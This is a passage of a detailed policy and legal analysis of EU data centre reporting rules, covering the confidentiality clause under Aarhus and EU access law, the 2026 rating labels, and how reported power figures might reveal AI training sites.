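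Authorities must therefore disclose the information unless an exception applies. Article 4(4)(d) of the Convention allows them to refuse if disclosure would harm commercial confidentiality that the law protects in order to protect a "legitimate economic interest". The same article requires them to interpret the exceptions restrictively, taking into account the public interest in disclosure and whether the information relates to emissions. They cannot refuse if the public interest outweighs the harm to the company.

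EU law repeats this test. Article 4(2) of Directive 2003/4/EC gives national authorities a similar commercial exception and requires them to weigh the interests "in every particular case". Under Regulation 1049/2001, an EU institution may withhold information to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

In Case C-266/09, which arose from a Dutch dispute over pesticide data, the Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that a legislature could not weigh the interests once for all requests through a general rule. A general rule may set criteria to help officials compare the interests, but officials must still examine each request individually. The confidentiality clause contains no criteria and, read literally, fixes the outcome before anyone has made a request.

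The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee, which examines complaints that parties have broken the treaty, reached a similar conclusion about Slovakia. The Slovak nuclear authority had drawn up a list of sensitive information that officials could never release, including information about radioactive waste and the facilities that supplied a power plant with water. The committee found that declaring whole categories of environmental information "unconditionally" confidential was incompatible with the Convention.

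The parallel is close, and the Slovak authority arguably had better reasons for secrecy because its list concerned nuclear plants. But the Slovak rule did not allow authorities to weigh the interest in disclosure against secrecy, whereas the EU clause refers to two laws that both require them to do so.

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the Convention, could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, called the clause a clear violation. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam said authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. The journalists don't mention any scholar who defended the clause, so it isn't clear how widely lawyers share this view.

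The Commission could defend the clause by reading it narrowly. The clause's second sentence makes the reports commercially confidential "in accordance with" Article 4(2) of each access law, and those articles contain the public-interest tests. The clause would then establish only that commercial interests are at stake, and officials would still have to weigh them against the public interest. EU courts already accept general presumptions of confidentiality for some files, such as those on mergers, provided that the person requesting access can rebut them. A court that wanted to avoid striking down the clause might favour the narrow reading.

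The clause's first sentence makes the narrow reading difficult because it requires officials to keep "all information" on individual data centres confidential. Officials have not applied the clause narrowly either. In an email to national authorities in early 2025, the Commission described confidentiality as an obligation.

If the narrow reading fails, the regulation's legal rank matters, because the Commission may use a delegated regulation to supplement the Energy Efficiency Directive but not to override access laws passed by Parliament and the Council. Papaevangelou made this argument in the request for Greek data. AlgorithmWatch adds that the clause contradicts the Directive itself, which allows secrecy only for specific kinds of information. The Commission can reply that Article 12(3) limits the database to aggregates. That is a good reason not to display each site's figures online,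 but it doesn't require officials to refuse every request for them.

### Whether energy and water use count as emissions

The challengers would have an easier case if the reports contained information on emissions. Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate* explains that the public interest in such information overrides commercial interests, so an authority can't withhold it on commercial grounds. Article 6(1) of Regulation (EC) No 1367/2006 sets this rule for EU institutions, and Directive 2003/4/EC has a matching rule for national authorities.

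In Case C-673/13 P, on documents about the weedkiller glyphosate, the Court of Justice held in 2016 that "emissions into the environment" has a broad meaning. Papaevangelou relied on this judgment. But the Court also held that information qualifies only if it helps the public understand what a source releases or foreseeably will release, for example how much and where, or what effects the release has. Information doesn't qualify just because it has a link to emissions, even a direct one.

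The fields in the European database do unequally well on that test.

| Reported figure | What it reveals about a release | Claim to be information on emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Energy from back-up generators | Exhaust gases from fuel burned on the site | Strong |
| Total energy use and reused waste heat | Approximately how much heat the site gives off | Arguable |
| Total energy use, as a guide to CO₂ | Emissions at power stations elsewhere, which depend on the electricity supply | Weak |
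| Water input | How much the site takes in, but not how much it discharges or evaporates | Weak |
| Installed IT power and server capacity | Nothing directly | Very weak |

Generators are the clearest case, because anyone with the reported figure and the type of fuel could calculate the CO₂ emissions. A diesel generator emits roughly 0.7 kg of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, so a site that generated 1 GWh this way released about 700 tonnes.

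Heat is the most interesting case. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) describes the reports as a source of data on heat and CO₂ emissions. The form has no CO₂ field, but a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and EU law on industrial pollution includes heat in its definition of an emission. A site that uses 168 GWh a year and supplies 42 GWh of heat to its neighbours gives off about:

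168 − 42 = 126 GWh

On this view, the energy figure is close to a measurement of an emission. The weakness of the argument is that electricity use in factories and office blocks would also count as emissions information, because they too turn most of their electricity into heat. A court might hesitate to go that far, and there is no well-known ruling on heat from data centres.

The case for disclosing water data is weaker, because the form records only the water that enters the site. At a site with evaporative cooling, much of that water leaves as vapour, but the form doesn't record how much. Water use is still environmental information, so officials would have to weigh a request for it in the ordinary way.

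The capacity fields matter most to a search for AI training sites, but they have the weakest claim to disclosure. If the challengers won on emissions alone, the public might get each site's energy use while the disclosure of installed power and server capacity was still weighed case by case. Energy use would still be enough to pick out the largest sites.

### The letter from Parliament

On 19 May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, asking the Commission to delete the clause before it finished revising the 2024 Regulation (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). They also asked whether the Commission had ever done a legal analysis of the clause. The answer would be valuable evidence in any later case, because it would show whether officials had weighed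 the competing interests at all.

The head of the European Environment Agency took up the demand later that month, saying that the EU must make technology companies disclose the ecological footprint of their data centres (Weise, 2026, *Don’t let Big Tech hide ecological cost of AI*). In June, *Skarp kritik mot moderata politikern efter hemlighetsbeskedet* (Jönsson, 2026) quoted one of the signatories, the Swedish member Jonas Sjöstedt, as saying that the lobbyists had "got bingo" at the Commission.

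The letter seems to have had little effect. Linklaters lists no change to the clause among the main differences between the March and July drafts of the rating regulation. Press coverage doesn't mention a public reply from Roswall. A letter from individual members doesn't bind the Commission. Parliament as a whole could have blocked the rating regulation by objecting to it, but that would have stopped the labels and left the original clause in force.

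### The complaint to the Aarhus committee

Lighthouse Reports filed its complaint against the Commission on Monday 28 September 2026, a week after the rating regulation came out. The organisation argues that the Commission has broken all three parts of the Convention, which cover access to information, public participation in decisions, and access to justice. It accuses the Commission of creating a "wall of silence" around the sector (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*). It also criticises the new labels for showing ratios instead of actual consumption, and attributes that choice to industry interests rather than any technical constraint.

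To Pontiki reports that the Commission did not respond to Politico's request for comment. Diego Solier, a conservative member of the European Parliament who works on the EU's plans for more digital capacity, said that transparency should be the starting point but also had to be proportionate. He did not comment on the complaint, which was not yet public.

The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee first has to decide whether the complaint is admissible. It was due to do so at its meeting in Geneva, which its *Session Program* (2026) lists for 9–13 November. Press coverage up to early December doesn't mention a decision. One possible difficulty is that the committee considers whether a complainant could have used other remedies, such as going to court.

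An admissible complaint could still take years. In a 2015 case about State aid decisions, the committee issued its findings in March 2021, and the EU changed its rules in 2025. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* describes this reform as a response to the committee. The committee can make findings and recommendations, but it can't annul an EU law. The parties to the Convention can endorse the findings and recommendations at meetings held about every four years. Endorsement gives the findings the status of an official interpretation of the Convention.

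According to Transparency International EU, the committee has found the EU non-compliant five times since the EU joined, and two of those cases are still open. All five findings concern access to justice or public participation, so a finding on access to information would be the first. The State aid reform suggests that such findings can eventually change EU law, though a change here would probably come too late to affect the first few rounds of labels.

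A court could do more than the committee. If the Commission refuses a request, the requester can ask it to reconsider, then challenge a second refusal in the EU's General Court and argue that the judges should disregard the clause because it conflicts with higher law. If a national authority refuses, the requester can go to a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice whether the clause is valid. Any of the refusals that Lighthouse Reports received could have led to such a case.

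Papaevangelou's request may be the closest to this stage. The Commission extended its deadline from 16 March to 9 April 2026 and then sent a detailed reply. Papaevangelou wrote back that deciding whether to go further would take some time.

### The clause after the 2026 rating regulation

The European Commission had to change the clause to introduce the labels, because it could not publish a label for an individual data centre while keeping all information on that centre confidential. Its March 2026 draft made the smallest change that would work. Officials must still treat all individual reports as confidential, but the reference to commercial interests no longer covers information that is part of the label, "in the form in which it appears on the label".

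Those last words are restrictive, because if a label showed only a site's efficiency class, the exact ratio behind the class would stay confidential, as would every other figure the label leaves out. The final wording may differ from the draft, but Lighthouse Reports wrote after the regulation's publication that the labels still don't show how much water a site uses or how much strain it puts on the grid.

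The exception creates a difficulty for the Commission's legal position. The Commission's memorandum to the March draft says that the information on the label respects trade secrets. The Commission therefore accepts that some facts about an individual data centre can be public without harming its operator's legitimate interests, whereas the 2024 clause treats every such fact as commercially sensitive. However, the Commission can now show that it considered the indicators and chose which ones to release. This is better evidence that it weighed the interests involved than anything it has published about the 2024 clause, but it still isn't the examination of each request that the Court required in Case C-266/09.

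The new wording takes effect twenty days after the rating regulation appears in the Official Journal, and the 2024 wording applies until then. Anyone who asks for a single site's total electricity use or installed power is likely to be refused under either wording.

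## Public labels for individual data centres from 2027

Once the 2026 rating regulation is in force, every data centre that reports to the European database will get a public label. The label names the site and its operator, and grades the site from A to G for energy efficiency and for water efficiency. It doesn't give the site's power, electricity use or water use.

### How the database issues a label

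Under the European Commission's March 2026 draft, the database automatically generates each label from the figures the operator has reported and sends it to the operator electronically, so operators don't need to apply. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027, three months after the operators' reporting deadline, and new ones follow every August. According to Linklaters, the July draft kept this date and the labels' one-year validity.

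A label issued in August 2027 will describe the calendar year 2026, so its newest figures will be nineteen and a half months old when it expires. They could get older, because if a Member State hasn't confirmed by 15 August that reporting on its territory is complete, the old labels there stay valid until it does, or until 31 December at the latest. In 2027 there will be no old labels to extend, so a country that confirms late would apparently leave its sites without labels until it does. Six Member States had no reporting sites in the first round.

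The database will hold the labels in a public area, in all the EU's official languages, and each label will have a QR code linking to its entry. Operators must also make the label available to anyone who asks, either on their own free website or by directing people to the database. The draft doesn't require a search function or a way to download all the labels at once. If the Commission provided neither, people would have to know about a site before they could look up its label, so the labels would be much less useful as a list.

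The draft has no opt-out, so large Dutch sites whose operators report to the database would get labels even if, like Google, those operators have kept their figures off the national list. An unopened site would also get a label if its developer volunteers figures. Exempt defence sites and sites whose operators don't report would not get labels. The outcome is less clear when an operator reports but leaves its energy use blank, as many Dutch operators have done, because the database can't work out a PUE class without that figure.

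### Whether the regulation is in force

Parliament and the Council can reject the regulation but can't amend it. Their two-month period to object ended on 21 November 2026, unless either asked for more time. Press coverage up to early December mentions neither an objection nor publication in the Official Journal, and the regulation takes effect only on the twentieth day after publication. On 7 October, ManagEnergy, an EU information service, still described the scheme as "proposed".

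The European Commission's 2024 Regulation appeared in the Official Journal three days after its two-month scrutiny period ended. On the same schedule, the rating regulation would have appeared around 24 November. But Parliament or the Council can extend the period by two months, to 21 January 2027. Parliament has used extra time on an energy regulation before. Denys reported in *Several ECR MEPs reject delegated act on low carbon hydrogen* that the period was extended until November so that the full Parliament could vote on an objection.

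An extension would not endanger the first labels, because the regulation would be in force for the reports due on 15 May 2027 if it appeared in the Official Journal by 25 April. Late publication is harder on operators, because the first labels use figures for 2026, and most of that year had passed before the Commission published its final text. The July draft requires operators to measure IT energy at the rack, and an operator that measured it at the UPS all year can't go back and do so.

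An objection looks unlikely, because the Commission gave way on the most contentious point, nuclear power, when it revised the March draft. According to E&E News' *10 EU nations demand nuclear be labeled sustainable in data center rules*, Commission officials argued that they had no political mandate to promote low-carbon sources other than renewables, and ten governments disputed this in a letter. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, also asked for nuclear energy and hydropower to count, Agence Europe reported in *Christophe Grudler calls on European Commission to include nuclear energy and hydropower* (2026). Hydropower is already renewable, so he may have been thinking of the draft's rule that renewable certificates had to come from plants no more than ten years old, which would exclude most European dams.

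The Commission had planned to present the label on 3 June with its technological sovereignty package, but held it back because of the nuclear dispute, according to *EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism* (Giordano and Pollet, 2026).

### What the label shows

The European Commission's March draft annexes list sixteen items for the label. Linklaters' comparison of the two drafts covers several of them. A press release from the technology trade association CCIA Europe on the September text, Peters (2026), *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, covers a few more.

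| Items in the March draft | What a reader would see | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Name, operator and type | Names as reported; enterprise, colocation or co-hosting | No reported change |
| Location | A NUTS3 statistical region | No reported change |
| Size category | One of five bands, the top one being above 10 MW | No reported change |
| Opening date and reporting period | Month and year of opening; the year the figures cover | No reported change |
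| PUE class and scale | A letter from A to G | Same limits in July (Linklaters); still A to G in September (Peters) |
| WUE class and scale | A letter from A to G | Same limits in July (Linklaters) |
| Energy sources | Shares of total energy from on-site renewables, purchase agreements and certificates | July draft added nuclear energy and a figure for new generating capacity (Linklaters) |
| Cooling degree days | How hot the region was that year | No reported change |
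| Grid functions | Yes or no | Kept in July (Linklaters) |
| Readiness to reuse waste heat | Yes or no | Kept in July (Linklaters) |
| QR code | A link to the label in the database | No reported change |

Linklaters listed only the main differences between the drafts, so the lack of a reported change is weaker evidence than a confirmation would be. The Commission could have changed the location or size field in September without attracting much comment, and these are the fields that matter most to a facility register.

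The label's test for waste heat is lenient. A site counts as ready to supply heat if it has the heat exchangers, pipes and meters to deliver it at the site boundary, even if nobody takes any. Operators already report how much heat is reused, but a site that releases all its heat into the air could have the same "yes" on its label as one that heats a town.

The label would also leave out some of the identity information on the form. It would list the operator but not the owner, so a landlord that leases a whole building to a cloud company would not appear. It would not include the ReferenceID, so outsiders could lose track of a site after a change of name or operator. The March draft adds a field to the form for any outside certification of the reported data, but the label doesn't include this field, so readers couldn't tell whether the figures had been checked.

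### The class limits

| Class | PUE | WUE (m³/MWh, the same as litres/kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | up to 1.15 | up to 0.1 |
| B | above 1.15, up to 1.25 | above 0.1, up to 0.2 |
| C | above 1.25, up to 1.35 | above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| D | above 1.35, up to 1.5 | above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| E | above 1.5, up to 1.7 | above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| F | above 1.7, up to 1.9 | above 0.8, up to 1.0 |
| G | above 1.9 | above 1.0 |

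The Commission set these limits after analysing the first round of reports. The average PUE of 1.36 in its published aggregates is just inside class D, while the European average of about 1.6 that officials cited in March is in class E. At a PUE of 1.36, the Commission's totals for 2025 (20.7 TWh of electricity and just over 8 million m³ of water) imply a WUE of roughly 0.5, which is also in class D.

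The classes carry no penalty, but the Commission is preparing minimum standards that would. Mereu gives the proposed limits as a PUE below 1.5 for existing sites by 2030, below 1.3 for the design of new sites, and below 1.4 for new sites within three years of opening. WUE would be capped at 0.4 by 2030. An existing site in PUE class E, F or G would therefore fail, as would any site below class C for water. Mereu expects the standards to become binding in the second quarter of 2027, but according to ManagEnergy, the Commission only plans to propose them that quarter.

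The Commission also intends to use the ratings in other laws, including the Cloud and AI Development Act.

### The first official EU-wide list of named sites

Commercial directories and journalists already list European data centres, but the labels would be the first official source to name individual sites across the whole EU and give each one's operator and region. If participation stays at its 2024 level, there would be about 770 labels.

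Someone looking for large AI sites could use the labels to rule out every site in the four lower size bands. In the first round, that would have left 55 sites. The labels would be much less useful for telling the remaining sites apart, because the top band has no upper limit.

Two invented sites illustrate this. One is a 12 MW cloud data centre that runs office software, and its equipment draws 60% of its installed power on average. The other is a 300 MW AI site whose equipment draws 80%. Both are co-hosting data centres that opened in March 2025.

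| | Office cloud site | AI site |
|---|---|---|
| **On the label** | | |
| Type | Co-hosting | Co-hosting |
| Size category | Above 10 MW | Above 10 MW |
| Opening date | March 2025 | March 2025 |
| PUE class | B | B |
| WUE class | C | C |
| Renewable energy | 100%, all from certificates | 100%, all from certificates |
| Grid functions | Yes | Yes |
| **Not on the label** | | |
| Installed IT power | 12 MW | 300 MW |
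| PUE | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| Total energy | 77 GWh | 2,460 GWh |
| WUE | 0.3 m³/MWh | 0.3 m³/MWh |
| Water input, all freshwater | 19,000 m³ | 631,000 m³ |

The two labels would differ only in name, operator and region, yet the AI site uses about 32 times as much energy and 33 times as much water as the cloud site. Class B covers PUE values from just above 1.15 to 1.25. At the AI site, the difference between the top and bottom of that range is about 210 GWh a year, nearly three times the cloud site's total consumption.

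A fast-growing site could appear in the wrong band because its reported power is a yearly average. A 4 MW site that grew to 40 MW at the start of November 2026 would report an average of 10 MW for the year, so its label would show the 2–10 MW band until August 2028.

The regional code is a smaller obstacle. NUTS3 regions generally have between 150,000 and 800,000 people, and in most of them a 300 MW data centre would be easy to find for anyone who knew its name and operator. Matching a label to a building would be harder around Frankfurt or Dublin, where one operator may have several sites close together.

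In a small country, the labels and the Commission's published national totals could together inadvertently reveal figures that the Commission has to keep confidential. Outsiders can already use the totals to estimate the power of a single dominant site, as with the hypothetical 60 MW site among three. The labels would name that site and give the size band of every other site in the country, making it easier to subtract the other sites from the total.

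### Industry objections

CCIA Europe objects that the same limits apply in Finland and southern Spain. Outside air can cool a Finnish data centre for most of the year, while a Spanish one needs more electricity or water for cooling. As Peters notes, a document accompanying the label will explain PUE in the context of local weather, but it won't change a data centre's class.

The March draft partly accounts for climate. The label shows the region's cooling degree days, which the database fills in automatically, and the recitals describe comparisons between data centres "located in the same area" or with similar characteristics. How fair a uniform scale is depends on what readers use the label for. A grid operator needs to know how much extra electricity a site uses per unit of computing, which is the same at a PUE of 1.4 in Seville as in Helsinki. An investor comparing how well two companies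 run their buildings would learn more from a scale adjusted for climate. The published class suits the grid operator better, but investors can use the cooling degree days to make a rough adjustment.

The association also argues that chasing a better water class could push operators towards cooling that uses more electricity. The two goals do conflict. In the earlier example, switching to evaporative cooling would raise the site's energy class from B to A but lower its water class from C to F. But Peters goes too far in describing the scheme as "restricting the use" of evaporative cooling, because a low class doesn't prohibit anything. Two separate letters show readers what the operator gained and gave up, which a single combined grade would hide. A WUE of 1.0 also matters far more where water is scarce, and only the explanatory document covers this.

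CCIA Europe's third complaint is about the new low-emission energy factor, which counts renewables and nuclear but, according to Peters, leaves out geothermal energy, clean hydrogen and electricity from batteries. Geothermal is a surprising item on that list, since EU law otherwise classes it as renewable. Leaving out batteries is reasonable, because their electricity is only as clean as the electricity used to charge them.

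Operators had raised concerns long before September. Alsop (2026) reported in *Beware unintended consequences* that the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, a group of more than 120 operators and associations, supported a rating but felt the Commission had not clearly heard its advice in key areas. Uptime Institute expected most operators to find the simplified label acceptable.

### Certificates and missing totals

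Campaigners and journalists have focused on how the label reports energy sources and on the consumption figures it omits. They object that an operator can run a data centre on coal or gas power at night and still report renewable energy by buying certificates for solar power that someone else generated during the day.

Suppose that a site draws a steady 10 MW, or 240 MWh a day, and its operator buys certificates from a solar farm that produces 30 MW for eight hours. The farm also generates 240 MWh, so the site counts as 100% renewable if the certificates only have to match over the year. If they had to match in each 15-minute period, only the 10 MW that the site used during those eight hours would count:

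8 hours × 10 MW = 80 MWh

That is a third of the day's consumption. AI training sites often run around the clock, so the gap between the two methods could be large for them.

The July draft dropped the 15-minute matching for the basic certificate figure. It also accepted certificates from connected bidding zones (areas with a single wholesale price), while the March draft had required them to come from the data centre's own zone. The Commission made the geographical change at the request of companies and lobby groups, which argued that the original rule would raise their costs, according to CBINEWS's *欧盟放宽数据中心排放评级规则，行业游说似乎比减排更有效* (2026), a Chinese trade report based on the Financial Times.

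The label's A to G classes depend only on PUE and WUE, which certificates cannot change, so Mereu is partly wrong to describe the looser rule as a loophole that lets fossil-fuelled sites earn high ratings. Certificates do affect the percentages printed elsewhere on the label. The label lists on-site generation and purchase agreements separately from certificates, so a careful reader can discount the certificates, but many readers will probably stop at "100% renewable". Mereu's more serious warning concerns the planned minimum standards, which would require 100% renewable energy. If operators could meet that requirement with annual certificates, the loophole would weaken a binding rule.

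The missing consumption figures, which Lighthouse Reports also criticised, are a bigger problem for anyone using the labels as a register. If the invented AI site cut its WUE from 0.3 to 0.1, its water class would rise from C to A, but it would still take in about 210,000 m³ a year, eleven times as much as the class C cloud site. A town would need that annual figure to decide whether its water supply can support the site.

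In its memorandum to the March draft, the Commission says it chose the items because they are the most relevant to the scheme's aims, respect trade secrets and closely follow the information it already publishes in aggregate. The last reason is unconvincing, because those aggregates include total energy and water use. News reports and lawyers have compared the scheme to the energy labels on household appliances, but the EU label on a fridge shows its annual electricity use in kilowatt-hours as well as its energy class.

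Trade secrecy is a better reason, at least for sites where competitors could learn something from the growth. But the Netherlands has already published that Microsoft's Middenmeer site used 1.17 TWh in 2025. Under the March design, the EU label would put the same site in the band above 10 MW.

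## Whether the reports could reveal an AI training site

An official with full access to the European database could tell a 12 MW office cloud from a 300 MW AI site at once, because the reports give each site's installed IT power. A public label would not show the difference. From the installed power, the official can estimate how much training a site's equipment could do in a year, but working out whether the site trains anything at all is much harder.

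### From installed power to training compute

The estimate takes two steps:

accelerators = installed IT power ÷ power per accelerator

total FLOP = accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × time

Power per accelerator includes each chip's share of the power used by the processors, network and storage around it. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) gives a rating of 10.2 kW for an eight-GPU H100 server, or about 1.3 kW per GPU. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation estimates the size of AI data centres from outside, adds 14% for other IT equipment, bringing the total to about 1.45 kW per GPU.

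As a first case, take 1.4 kW per accelerator, a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (about what an H100 can do with 16-bit numbers) and 40% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve 40% of their peak on average. A site at the 500 kW reporting threshold could then hold:

500 kW ÷ 1.4 kW = 357 accelerators

Over a year, or 31.5 million seconds, they could perform:

357 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million = 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

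A 10 MW site would have about 7,100 accelerators and would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 41 days.

The figure of 40% of peak may be a little low. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models give developers a similar hardware-based method for estimating training compute. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a worked example in which 370,000 H100-hours come to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, or about 49% of peak. At that rate, the 10 MW site would need 33 days.

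Newer hardware changes the result much more. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* describes a Portuguese site with 33 MW of IT power and Nvidia B300 chips, whose combined peak is 6.30 × 10¹⁹ operations per second with 8-bit numbers:

6.30 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 33,000 kW = 1.9 × 10¹⁵ per second per kW

The first case has only 0.7 × 10¹⁵. About half of the difference comes from the number format, since a chip can do roughly twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers.

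| | H100s, 16-bit | B300s, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP in a year at 500 kW | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 500 kW | 810 days | 303 days |
| Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 10 MW | 41 days | 15 days |
| Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 100 MW | 4 days | 1.5 days |
| Power needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days | 4.5 MW | 1.7 MW |

Both columns assume 40% utilisation, which is probably optimistic for 8-bit training. At 30%, the 10 MW site with B300s would take 20 days.

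The official would have to guess which chips a site has. The server-capacity field doesn't help, because its benchmark doesn't measure accelerators. The opening date helps a little with a new site but not with an old one that has changed its equipment. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per kW, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis can perform 2.3 × 10¹⁵. The next building at Sines should reach about 4.4 × 10¹⁵. An official who applied the 2026 figure to that building would underestimate its capacity by more than half.

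All these results are upper limits, because they assume that the operator has filled the whole site with accelerators and uses all of them for a single training run. But in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, researchers say that AI developers use much of their computing for experiments that test training methods before a long run. If the operator reported the rated load of a half-empty hall instead of its installed demand, the limit is also twice as high as it should be.

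The reported IT energy also limits how much training a site could have done. On the B300 figures, 10²⁵ FLOP takes 3.6 GWh at full rated power. A site that used 0.5 GWh in a year almost certainly didn't train a model with that much compute, whatever chips it had. But the average site in the first reporting round used 15.5 GWh for its computers, so this test would rule out few large sites.

### The AI Act's threshold and the largest models

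The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, but developers can contest this with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Hardly any model exceeded the threshold when the EU negotiated it in 2023. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 that did, including Mistral Large 2, from the French developer Mistral. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens more would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it despite requests from experts and governments.

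The largest models are far above the threshold. An Epoch AI summary puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have since released much stronger models without disclosing their compute. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. This is an outsider's guess, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year.

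The next table gives the power and energy that a 90-day run of each size would need, based on the B300 figures and assuming the equipment draws its full rated power.

| Training run | FLOP | IT power | IT energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act threshold | 10²⁵ | 1.7 MW | 3.6 GWh |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 MW | 7.6 GWh |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 84 MW | 182 GWh |
| Leading 2026 model (forum estimate) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 219 MW | 473 GWh |

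Installed power rules out few sites in a search for those that could train a model past the legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The median site in the first reporting round had 1.3 MW, enough to pass that threshold in about four months if the operator filled it with B300s. Around half of the sites in the database are at least that large, and nearly all of those are used for something other than AI training.

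Power is a much better filter for models at the 2026 frontier. A developer could train one on a smaller site by taking longer, but even a six-month run would need about 110 MW. Few EU data centres are that large, and after removing entries with the wrong units, an official could phone the operators of all these large sites in a day.

### Signs of training in the annual figures

Several fields on the form might show what a site's computers are doing. Inference, scientific supercomputing and cryptocurrency mining can produce similar figures, though.

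| Sign | AI training | AI inference | Supercomputing | Cryptocurrency mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average load | High when busy | High when busy | Usually high | Very high, except when operators pause to save on electricity |
| Power per square metre | High | High | High | Often high |
| Coolant temperature | Warm with liquid cooling | Warm with liquid cooling | Warm with liquid cooling | Warm if the machines sit in liquid |
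| Redundancy | Sometimes low | Usually high | Often low | Low |
| External traffic | Low | Low for text, higher for video | Low to moderate | Very low |

#### Steady load

The average load is the year's IT energy as a share of what the equipment would use at full power:

average load = IT energy ÷ (installed IT power × 8,760 hours)

A training run might raise this figure. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems AI causes, describes training as thousands of accelerators working at or near rated power for days to months. Power use for inference rises and falls with user demand over the day and week.

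However, the estimated difference between training and inference is small. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) used synthetic load profiles for one representative day of each workload. Average load was 98.7% of the day's peak for training and 92.3% for inference. These percentages are relative to that day's peak, not the site's installed power, so a site using only half its installed power could have an equally high percentage.

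Vercellino and colleagues had better data. They measured H100 servers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado every tenth of a second, then used the measurements to simulate a year at a 10 MW data centre running a mix of training and fine-tuning jobs (fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a new task) and a year at a 1 MW inference site. "Servers in use" in the table is the average share of servers with work to do.

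| Servers in use | Average load, training site | Average load, inference site |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 40% | 36% | 39% |
| 60% | 47% | 53% |
| 80% | 59% | 66% |

The inference site had the higher average load in every case. Even with all its servers busy, the training site never drew more than about 73% of its rated power. The simulated jobs used at most 16 servers each, and one huge run might load the equipment more heavily. Earlier measurements in cloud data centres, which Vercellino and colleagues cite, suggest this. Training left only about 3% of the available capacity unused at its power peaks, compared with 21% for inference. But those figures describe peaks, and the form would give an official only the annual average.

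Average load is more useful for separating AI sites from ordinary ones. Epoch AI puts the average consumption of large AI data centres at 60–80% of capacity. The Commission's published totals imply that sites in the database used about 12 TWh for computing in 2024, with 6.4 GW of installed equipment:

12.1 TWh ÷ (6.4 GW × 8,760 hours) = 22%

Blank energy fields and rated loads probably make this figure too low. A large site at 70% would still stand out, and an official could reasonably ask its operator why.

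#### Power density

*AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) gives 7–10 kW per rack for traditional IT facilities and 30–100 kW for AI ones. On the EU form, operators report computer-room area instead of the number of racks. Assuming each rack takes up 2.5 m², including its share of the aisles, these figures convert to about 3–4 kW per square metre for traditional facilities and 12–40 kW for AI ones.

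That gap is wide, and operators filled in both fields more reliably than most in the first round. Density is therefore probably the best single sign of AI equipment. It fails at mixed sites, because the form gives only one total for all the computer rooms. Suppose that a site has 1,000 m² of AI equipment at 20 kW per square metre and 4,000 m² of ordinary servers at 1.5 kW:

(20 MW + 6 MW) ÷ 5,000 m² = 5.2 kW per square metre

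This looks like a slightly crowded data centre for office cloud services, although it contains 20 MW of accelerators. A new AI hall would also look ordinary before most of its racks are installed.

#### Coolant temperature

Under the 2024 Regulation, operators measure the temperature of the fluid that cools the equipment as it enters the heat exchangers at the edge of the computer room. Air usually leaves ordinary servers at 30–40°C, while water from liquid-cooled chips can be at 50°C or more. But the European Commission asks for an average over the year and across every measurement point, so a site with one liquid-cooled hall and three air-cooled ones would report a temperature in between. More than a quarter of operators left the temperature field blank in the first round.

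European supercomputing centres were also cooling their machines with warm water long before the current AI boom, partly so that they could heat nearby buildings.

#### Redundancy

Redundancy is the only field that might distinguish training from inference. A training program saves its progress at intervals, so it can restart from the last copy after a power cut, whereas a chatbot outage disrupts service to users immediately. A developer building only for training could therefore spend less on back-up equipment. Epoch AI has found that back-up generators at the largest AI sites increasingly cover much less than peak power.

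But a developer that wants to use the building for inference later has good reason to pay for the back-up, as does a landlord that doesn't know who its next tenant will be. A high redundancy level is therefore little evidence of how a site is used. A low level at a 100 MW site would be better evidence of AI training, once the official had ruled out a cryptocurrency mine.

#### Data traffic

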